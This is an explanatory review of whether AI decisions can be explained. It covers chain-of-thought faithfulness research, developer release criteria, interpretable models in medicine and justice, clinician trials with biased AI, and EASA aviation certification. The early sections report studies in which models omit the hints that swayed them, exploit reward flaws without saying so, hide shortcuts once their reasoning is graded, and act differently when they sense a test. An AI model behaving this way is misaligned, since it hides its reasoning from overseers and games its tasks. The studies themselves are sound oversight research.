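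Researchers test a model's explanations of its answers by planting an influence and checking whether the explanations mention it. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave two models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and such biases cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points in some tests. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, one mentioned the bias.

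Those models were not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models that were. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where exploiting a flaw earned points. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

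Another study looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another, then the reverse. A model that argues for "yes" both times has probably fitted its argument to the answer. The rates differed enormously:

| Model | Pairs with signs of unfaithful reasoning |
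|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

Yang cites this study to support the claim that written steps do not faithfully reflect the computation inside a model. The better models' figures are weak support for such a general claim. But they are not reassuring either, because a consistent argument can still leave out what decided the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the best score here, is the same model that did not mention three-quarters of its hints.

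Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. A model can use a hint without working anything out, but it probably can't plan complicated sabotage that way. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models could hide such plans only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Reading the reasoning can still expose a lot of cheating even when the record is incomplete. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

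Training can remove this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words associated with cheating became 61% rarer, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start.

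The run was small and not part of any released model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. In that run, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Anthropic has the problem too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, has a section on how much Anthropic exposed written reasoning to grading pressure.

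The finding should worry anyone who wants the law to require explanations, because if regulators approve models whose reasoning reads well, developers have a reason to train for that, and investigators could lose the best evidence they can easily get. Some models can already largely control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on a test of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist.

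### What developers require before release

No major developer of general-purpose models has made being able to explain a model's decisions a condition of releasing it. The closest any has come to a public commitment is a research goal. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He set the company a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He imagined something like a brain scan for models becoming a key part of testing and releasing the most capable ones, but he did not propose delaying releases until it existed.

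Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to hopes of this kind a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. His main worry is that current tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, so deception could be present there even when the tools find no sign of it. He does not think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, since a capable model may detect that it is being tested. He recommends using several imperfect safeguards together, including interpretability.

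Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. A tool that found 95% of a model's problems would meet Amodei's target but might still miss the deliberate deception that concerns Nanda. Nanda's point matters more for the precondition rule, because the rule requires a method that investigators can rely on after any serious failure, and he sees no such method in prospect.

Developers use interpretability as supporting evidence. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 reports that the model's output included suspicions of being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Researchers suppressed internal features linked to such suspicions. In some tests the model then behaved worse, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Studying its outputs alone could not have shown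 this so directly. Anthropic still released the model, partly because its behaviour remained at least about as good as that of earlier models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same supporting role. Some developers use interpretability to monitor models in use and to supplement their tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. But it is unclear how much practical value the techniques add to other methods.

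Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind actual releases. The company bases its case that misalignment poses little risk of catastrophe on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The eight claims do not include one that anyone can establish why a model made a particular decision. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says the company now rates the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

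METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

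Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers could not run their own diagnostic experiments on the models. Outsiders usually can't, because most interpretability methods require the weights, as Orgad and colleagues point out, and the companies with the most powerful models generally keep those secret.

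Limited capabilities are a reasonable basis for releasing a system that nobody can fully diagnose, because its failures would do little damage. This argument stops working as the system improves, even if the safeguards stay the same. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on it when the models were much weaker. A year later, in November 2026, METR had far more access to Anthropic's data and examined a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

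## What does interpretability cost, and do explanations help people catch errors?

If nobody can fully diagnose a large neural network, one solution is to use a simpler model that people can read. The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes, so requiring them could lead to deaths. How much accuracy they lose depends mainly on the kind of data.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models, neural networks.

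The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about a patient, scored 0.77.

The project also trained a less accurate model made of if-then rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American scientific society AAAS, Caruana recalls that the model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than the average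 patient. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed this fault. Asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so rating them low-risk improved a network's score.

Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had also learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk, although nobody had found that pattern in it. They could have removed asthma from the network's inputs and retrained it, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else was wrong with it. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the network might have rated them low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had the same fault, but in a single weight that they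 could change by hand.

The network was probably easier to check than it seems from this story. The data used in the 2015 paper contain 46 facts about each patient. A researcher could change "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk rose. Testing all 46 facts this way would not take long, and there are only 1,035 pairs of facts to test. But in a network, the effect of changing one fact can depend on everything else about the patient, whereas a weight in logistic regression is the same for everyone.

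Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + contributions from 10 pairs of facts

Each f is a curve learned from the data that people can inspect on a graph. A patient with a 10% risk of death has log-odds of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, raising the log-odds to −1.2 and the risk to 23%. The curve for asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers could remove this effect by setting the curve to zero. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These patterns went unnoticed in the original project and may have the same explanation.

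Caruana and colleagues compared this model with others, and repeated the comparison on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Can people read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (each correcting the ones before) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
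| Curves only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so it was roughly as accurate as the new model. Choosing a readable model therefore meant losing some accuracy in the 1990s but almost none by 2015, because researchers had found a better kind of readable model.

However, the model that predicts hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, each with its own graph. Caruana and colleagues showed that a doctor can check a single prediction by looking at the few terms that matter most for that patient. But few people would study all 4,456 graphs, and a fault like the asthma rule could be in any of them.

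Reading a model also isn't enough to tell whether it is faulty, because that depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know who is likely to die under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

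### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that results like these are normal. On well-prepared tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests, simple models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones. High-stakes decisions based on such data therefore do not need a black box.

She also rejects the compromise of keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation always matched the model, it could replace the model, so it must sometimes be wrong. If it is wrong in one case in ten, the user doesn't know which cases those are.

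Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. She reports that a machine-learned model that fits in one sentence is similarly accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Clerical errors are also less likely with the short model. If staff mistype 1% of answers, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

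The comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so the obstacle is secrecy rather than complexity. The result may also mean that reoffending is hard to predict from anyone's record, in which case a more complicated model would predict it little better.

Readable models have other costs. The algorithm behind the one-sentence model, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises

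share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule is included only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, even for a small dataset, and solving the Florida problem in under a minute required new mathematics. Specialists also have to decide what counts as readable in their field, and many organisations have nobody trained to build such models. Companies have little reason to pay for this work, because they can hardly charge for each use of a rule that anyone can memorise.

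Rudin replies that in high-stakes work, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. Understanding a model can even help analysts make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and retraining the models.

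She suggests two possible laws. The first would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This is much milder than the precondition rule, since it would permit a network that nobody can diagnose if it were slightly more accurate than any interpretable model. The second would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Compliance would take little work for tabular data, and it would replace a general argument about accuracy with figures for each use.

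### Images, language and driving

Rudin wrote that she had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but the applications she lists, in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, mostly involve tables with meaningful columns. The individual pixels of a photograph don't have that kind of meaning. A model could fit a separate, easily read curve to each of a million pixels, but nobody could tell from any of those curves whether the photograph contained a cyclist.

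She accepts that neural networks greatly improved accuracy on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, but she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Orgad and colleagues mention one approach, the concept bottleneck model, which first estimates concepts that people have chosen and then uses them to make its decision. In the car that braked late, a network might estimate whether there is a bicycle, whether it has a trailer and whether it is moving, and a short rule would decide when to brake. An engineer could see at once that the network had missed the trailer.

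However, the step from pixels to "trailer" would be as opaque as before. The car would also lose any useful information that its designers had not thought to name, such as a wobble that suggests a cyclist is about to turn. The loss of accuracy depends on how completely people can list what matters, and such a list is easier to make for a skin lesion than for a busy street.

Requiring an inherently interpretable model sacrifices the most ability in language tasks. A readable model that counts words may be good enough to sort complaints by subject, but nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software as a large language model does. Requiring one for such work would mean giving up nearly all of the ability.

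In driving, perception depends on images, but planning starts from a list of objects with positions and speeds, which is much closer to a table. A carmaker with a modular system could therefore use readable rules for planning even if it needs opaque networks for perception. A company that trains a single network to turn camera images directly into steering gives up that option.

### Hinton's surgeon

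Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has long opposed making explanations a legal requirement. In an interview at a 2018 conference in Montreal, quoted in the forensic science paper *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he named this as one policy question where his technical knowledge was relevant. His reasoning resembles the double standard argument. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he points out that people can recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

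Hinton's best-known example concerns a cancer patient who can choose between two surgeons. One is an AI that nobody can explain, with a 90% cure rate. The other is a human with an 80% cure rate. Hinton asks whether the AI should be illegal. A ban would mean ten fewer cures for every hundred patients.

This is a good argument against an absolute ban, but it assumes that the cure rates are known. That is realistic for cancer surgery, where cures and failures are both common. A trial with about 200 patients for each surgeon would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in their cure rates. In some other fields, the evidence takes much longer to gather. Showing that driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take billions of miles of driving.

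It also assumes that the average applies to this patient. Suppose 5% of patients have an unusual anatomy, and the AI cures 20% of them and about 94% of everyone else. Its overall rate is still 90%, but patients with the unusual anatomy would be far better off with the human surgeon.

The patient in the example chooses only once, so a repair next year won't help them. But a hospital that performs 10,000 of these operations will have 1,000 failures. If engineers can find and remove the cause of half of them, the cure rate rises to 95%, a gain half as large as the AI's advantage over the human. The example leaves out this benefit of diagnosis because it covers only one decision.

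Hinton's comparison also leaves out other options. The patient might prefer a human surgeon who uses the AI's advice, or an AI that cures 89% and whose failures engineers can trace. Rudin claims that an option like the 89% AI usually exists, which is plausible for a risk score but much less so for a machine that has to interpret live images of an operation. If only Hinton's two surgeons are available and the difference in their cure rates is well established, most patients would have good reason to choose the AI.

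### What the public prefers

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, gave members of the public a similar choice in seven studies with 2,475 participants. Participants still wanted an AI to be explainable when told to assume that it was accurate. They rated how much this mattered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. The ratings changed little when the AI's accuracy varied between 60% and 90%.

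In later studies, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In a representative US sample of 1,344 people, the average answer favoured accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high. People therefore cared most about explanations when the stakes were high, but were also most willing then to give them up for accuracy.

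The preference was modest, though. The average was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, and higher stakes had a tiny effect. The ends of the slider are also unrealistic, since an AI that is never right would be useless. Real choices are more like 90% versus 88% accuracy, and this experiment does not show how many points of accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

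*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members, that spent five days comparing three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. In two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explainability as much or more, partly because explanations give people a chance to learn and do better next time. The sample is small, but the distinction makes sense, because a patient mainly wants to get well, whereas someone refused a job or a loan may want to know what to change.

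Hardly any of these participants had to work with an AI, but doctors do, and a doctor who distrusts an accurate tool may ignore it. Hatherley and colleagues therefore argue in *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) that a less accurate but interpretable system may do more for patients' health than a more accurate black box. Some people have called the preference for interpretable systems a lethal prejudice, but Hatherley suggests the phrase may fit the preference for black boxes instead. This argument does not apply to Hinton's surgeon, which operates without a doctor's agreement. For tools that give advice, the argument depends on whether seeing the reasons helps doctors accept good advice and reject bad advice.

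### Doctors and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without help and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the AI. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

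| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased AI did much more harm than the standard AI did good, and the explanations hardly helped. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians still followed its advice.

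With the biased AI, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The study therefore does not rule out that explanations undo more than half of the damage, but it shows that nobody should rely on them to do so. Clinicians might also be more careful with real patients than in a survey, although they would usually have less time.

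Other trials have mostly tested whether explanations help when the AI is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest among those who saw counterfactual images, which were altered just enough to change the AI's answer. However, people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them notice an error.

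*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but its researchers gave clinicians only correct advice, a limitation they acknowledge. An explanation that only made advice more persuasive would improve accuracy in such a trial, but would reduce accuracy when the advice was wrong.

### When people can see the whole model

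The explanations in these medical trials were post-hoc, so Rudin could reply that doctors would do better with a model they could read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested readable models in experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple formula based on either two or eight facts about each flat. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. Since the predictions were the same, any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

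People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But for ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black-box model that used eight facts.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the formula could have spotted the reason, but they corrected the prediction less than those who did not see it. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

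Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual flat. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model's estimate, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

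The participants were members of the public with no money at stake in the price, and a trained valuer might have noticed the bathrooms. But the experiments contradict the assumption that people who can read a model will catch its errors. They also suggest two simple remedies, asking people for their own judgement first and warning them about unusual cases. A hospital could use both even with a black box, if it had a way to detect the unusual cases.

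### Users and engineers

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. A heatmap can show that a model relied on part of a lung, but not whether relying on it was justified, so the doctor has to guess. They recommended testing models thoroughly, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, and cautioned against requiring explanations.

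The trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published two years later, supports the first part of this argument. The asthma case counts against the second part. If other hospitals also sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, testing the network on their records would have confirmed the dangerous pattern. To catch the error, somebody had to see what a model had learned and realise that the hospital was about to change the treatment that had produced the pattern.

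*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that doctors who cannot follow an AI's reasoning cannot detect bias in its results and have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. The evidence so far suggests explanations do little to help doctors detect bias. They may be more useful in a disagreement. If an AI suggests pneumonia and the doctor suspects heart failure, a heatmap over a faint shadow at least shows her where to look again. She should then judge the shadow for herself rather than treat the heatmap as further evidence for pneumonia.

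The same heatmap can be much more useful to engineers than to doctors. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of realising from any one heatmap that an AI is relying on bone density. A doctor who sees one patient will probably miss the problem. Engineers who review heatmaps for 50 patients have a 99.5% chance of noticing it at least once, if the chances are independent, and once is enough to start an investigation. They can then test the suspicion by altering the bones in the images, and retrain the model for everyone. They also have more time and can compare patients side by side.

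Even Rudin, who wants people to stop explaining black boxes, accepts that explanations can help catch errors. She describes a network for reading X-rays that Zech and colleagues found was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine rather than a disease. She thinks either an interpretable model or an explanation method would have exposed this.

Researchers and doctors found the asthma rule in much the same way, by discussing the model at a project meeting before any patient depended on it. A doctor on a night shift who saw a low risk score with "asthma" listed among the reasons might have assumed that the score reflected evidence she didn't have.

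Orgad and colleagues point out that doctors' complaints about unreliable explanations can reveal faults to engineers. For this to work, doctors need a way to report a strange heatmap, and someone at the company must collect the reports and look for patterns. A single report of a heatmap over a patient's ribs may mean very little, but twenty from different hospitals would give engineers a good reason to examine the model.

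## How does aviation treat a system that cannot be fully explained?

Airlines have to report serious faults to regulators, who look for patterns across whole fleets. Regulators have let aircraft with unexplained faults carry passengers, despite aviation's reputation for never flying anything that engineers don't understand. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants to hold AI to that standard. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about Europe's proposed rules, it calls black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. This position is close to the precondition rule, which aviation nearly meets for ordinary software.

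### A requirement behind every line

Companies that write software for airliners usually follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011 that American and European regulators accept. They begin with what the system must do, such as allowing reverse thrust only on the ground. They break this down into detailed requirements and write code to meet them. For the three most critical levels of software, they must be able to trace the code back to those requirements. If a line serves no requirement, either a requirement is missing or the line should not be there.

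The amount of evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious injuries or deaths | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
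| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose the code allows reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough, because it runs the statement that allows reverse thrust. Level B also requires a test in which the code blocks reverse thrust. Level A requires a third test, to show that changing either condition alone can change the result.

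If reverse thrust came on in the air, engineers could trace the behaviour to a line of code and then to a requirement, but they couldn't tell from this whether the requirement was right. The software in the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018 relied on a single sensor, as Boeing had specified. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, also doesn't produce a failure rate. Regulators rely on a disciplined process because no test could confirm aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

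### Why a trained network does not fit

A neural network would pass the coverage tests too easily. The code that runs it is mostly one short loop, so running it on a single picture of a runway might execute nearly every line. Passing would show almost nothing about how the network handles the next picture, which depends on the weights.

In a neural network with several million weights, nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement such as "find the runway". A runway looks different in every light and from every angle, so engineers cannot break that requirement down into a description of pixels, which is why they need a network. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour.

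### Learning assurance

EASA set out its alternative in March 2024, in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Issue 2 covers two levels of AI. A Level 1 system helps a person who makes every decision. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself while a person watches and can override it.

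Every project starts with an assessment of safety, security and ethics. The maker then has to provide what EASA calls learning assurance, which is evidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. For a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, one of EASA's own examples, the main steps would be roughly these:

1. The maker defines the operating domain, including the weather, the brightness of the image and the blur from vibration.
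2. It collects and labels images that represent this domain, and divides them into separate sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. It trains the network, shows that it can reproduce the training, and estimates how much worse the network might do on new images.
4. It tests whether small changes in the image or adverse conditions upset the result.
5. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and repeats the tests, because the conversion can alter the network's behaviour.
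6. It checks the finished system against the original requirements.

A maker has to repeat some of this work after a change. If it moves the same network to a different computer, it can keep its images and labels but must test the network on the new hardware. To use the network for a different job, it has to repeat nearly all of the work.

Aviation relies on a defined operating domain for much of what traceability provides in ordinary software. Engineers can't trace an output to the requirement that produced it, but they can tell whether the system was operating in conditions for which they had tested it. They therefore need to describe those conditions well. A manufacturer could list fog, rain and darkness but overlook a runway with fresh tar stripes. Werner, Christensen and colleagues note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's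 approach depends on such definitions but lacks further guidance on them.

Even within the domain, tests can't rule out rare errors. If a network makes no mistakes on 300,000 independent images, the 3/n rule shows only that it probably errs on no more than one in 100,000. At that rate, a network processing ten pictures a second would give a wrong answer about every three hours. One wrong answer need not spoil a landing, since the system can compare it with the answers for the pictures before and after. But successive pictures look alike, so a network that misreads one may well misread the next fifty.

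### Explanations for engineers, investigators and pilots

EASA treats explainability as two tasks. One serves engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need detail about how inputs lead to outputs and have time to study it. The maker has to identify these people, establish what they need to know and choose methods that provide it. For image networks, EASA suggests heatmaps and pictures that strongly activate parts of the network, though it calls these methods illustrative. That caution is sensible, because several popular heatmap methods have done badly in tests.

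The system should also report a confidence estimate and check that its inputs lie within the operating domain. These monitors can warn of fog that was absent from the training data. They are less likely to help in cases like the sticky note on the stop sign, where the network gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

The other task is to give pilots and air traffic controllers an explanation that is clear, relevant and short enough for the moment. For example, EASA says a system that can lower the landing gear should alert the crew beforehand, because the gear affects how the plane flies. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards. A system that only helps a pilot perceive things, such as one that highlights other aircraft, needs no explanations beyond what the existing rules for cockpit displays require.

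EASA also requires explanations for pilots to be valid. It suggests ways to meet most of its objectives for these explanations, but none for validity. That is a serious gap, because an explanation can be clear and timely but still false. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system from the company Kairós that helps crews compare options and is meant to let them trace its reasoning. A regulator would still need to test whether the reasoning shown to the crew determined the advice.

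One objective goes further and comes closest to the precondition rule. Under it, makers should design a system that can diagnose its own failure and report to the user what went wrong and why. This is realistic for a broken camera or an overheated processor, but much harder for a gap in training, because a network that could identify why it had misread a runway would probably have read it correctly.

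### What the recorder keeps

EASA's provisions on data recording may help diagnosis more than its provisions on explanations. Recording must start no later than the AI does and continue for as long as the AI operates. Airlines use the data to monitor everyday safety, and manufacturers use it to detect drift from the conditions they assumed. The record must also allow accident investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see when communication between the crew and the system broke down. On an aircraft, the record must be stored in memory that can survive a crash.

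If the weights stay fixed during flight, investigators can recompute every neuron's activity by replaying the recorded inputs, without having recorded that activity in flight. They can then remove the tar stripes from the images and see whether the network finds the runway. They need the maker's cooperation for this, and EASA expects organisations to let internal and external parties audit their systems.

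### When the black box stays closed

EASA bases the last part of its AI framework, safety risk mitigation, on the expectation that engineers may not always be able to open the black box "to a sufficient extent". If a maker can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, it has to decide whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection.

For the runway camera, that layer might be a conventional program that compares the network's estimate of the plane's position with satellite navigation. If the two differ by more than a set distance, the program disconnects the network and alerts the crew to abandon the approach. The program can do this without diagnosing the network's error, but it needs its own source of information and must react while the plane is still high enough to climb away. EASA does not let makers use this protection to make up for a poor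 safety or security assessment.

A backup can catch every dangerous output without being able to replace the main system, because its job can be much easier. For example, aborting a landing approach safely takes less skill than completing it. But some functions have no such safe alternative, and these tend to be the most critical.

EASA therefore would not initially accept machine learning in aircraft components that need level A or B, and it applied similar limits to air traffic control. For networks that learn without labelled examples, it would accept only level D. In ordinary design, a maker can sometimes develop a component to a lower level if an independent component protects against its failure. EASA did not allow this for components within the AI part of a system, so a maker could not avoid the limit by adding a backup.

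EASA says it set the limit because experience is limited and engineers do not yet have accepted ways of meeting some of the hardest objectives, not because nobody can explain the networks. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows. It could therefore accept a level B network that nobody can explain, if somebody finds another convincing way to show that the network is safe. The European Cockpit Association's standard would not allow this.

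### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for turning this guidance into formal specifications. The proposal changes the framework's legal status more than its content. EASA told Halldale that it covers explainability, risk mitigation and records that support investigations, and that it initially keeps the limit on criticality. The proposal also forbids safety-related systems from learning in service. Makers have to train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled change. This helps diagnosis because investigators can examine the same network that was flying.

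The proposal is not yet in force. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the person in charge may be far away or absent. Issue 2 had already noted that a system with no user needs no explanations for users. At Level 3, only engineers, regulators and investigators would be left to notice a mistake, most of them after it had happened.

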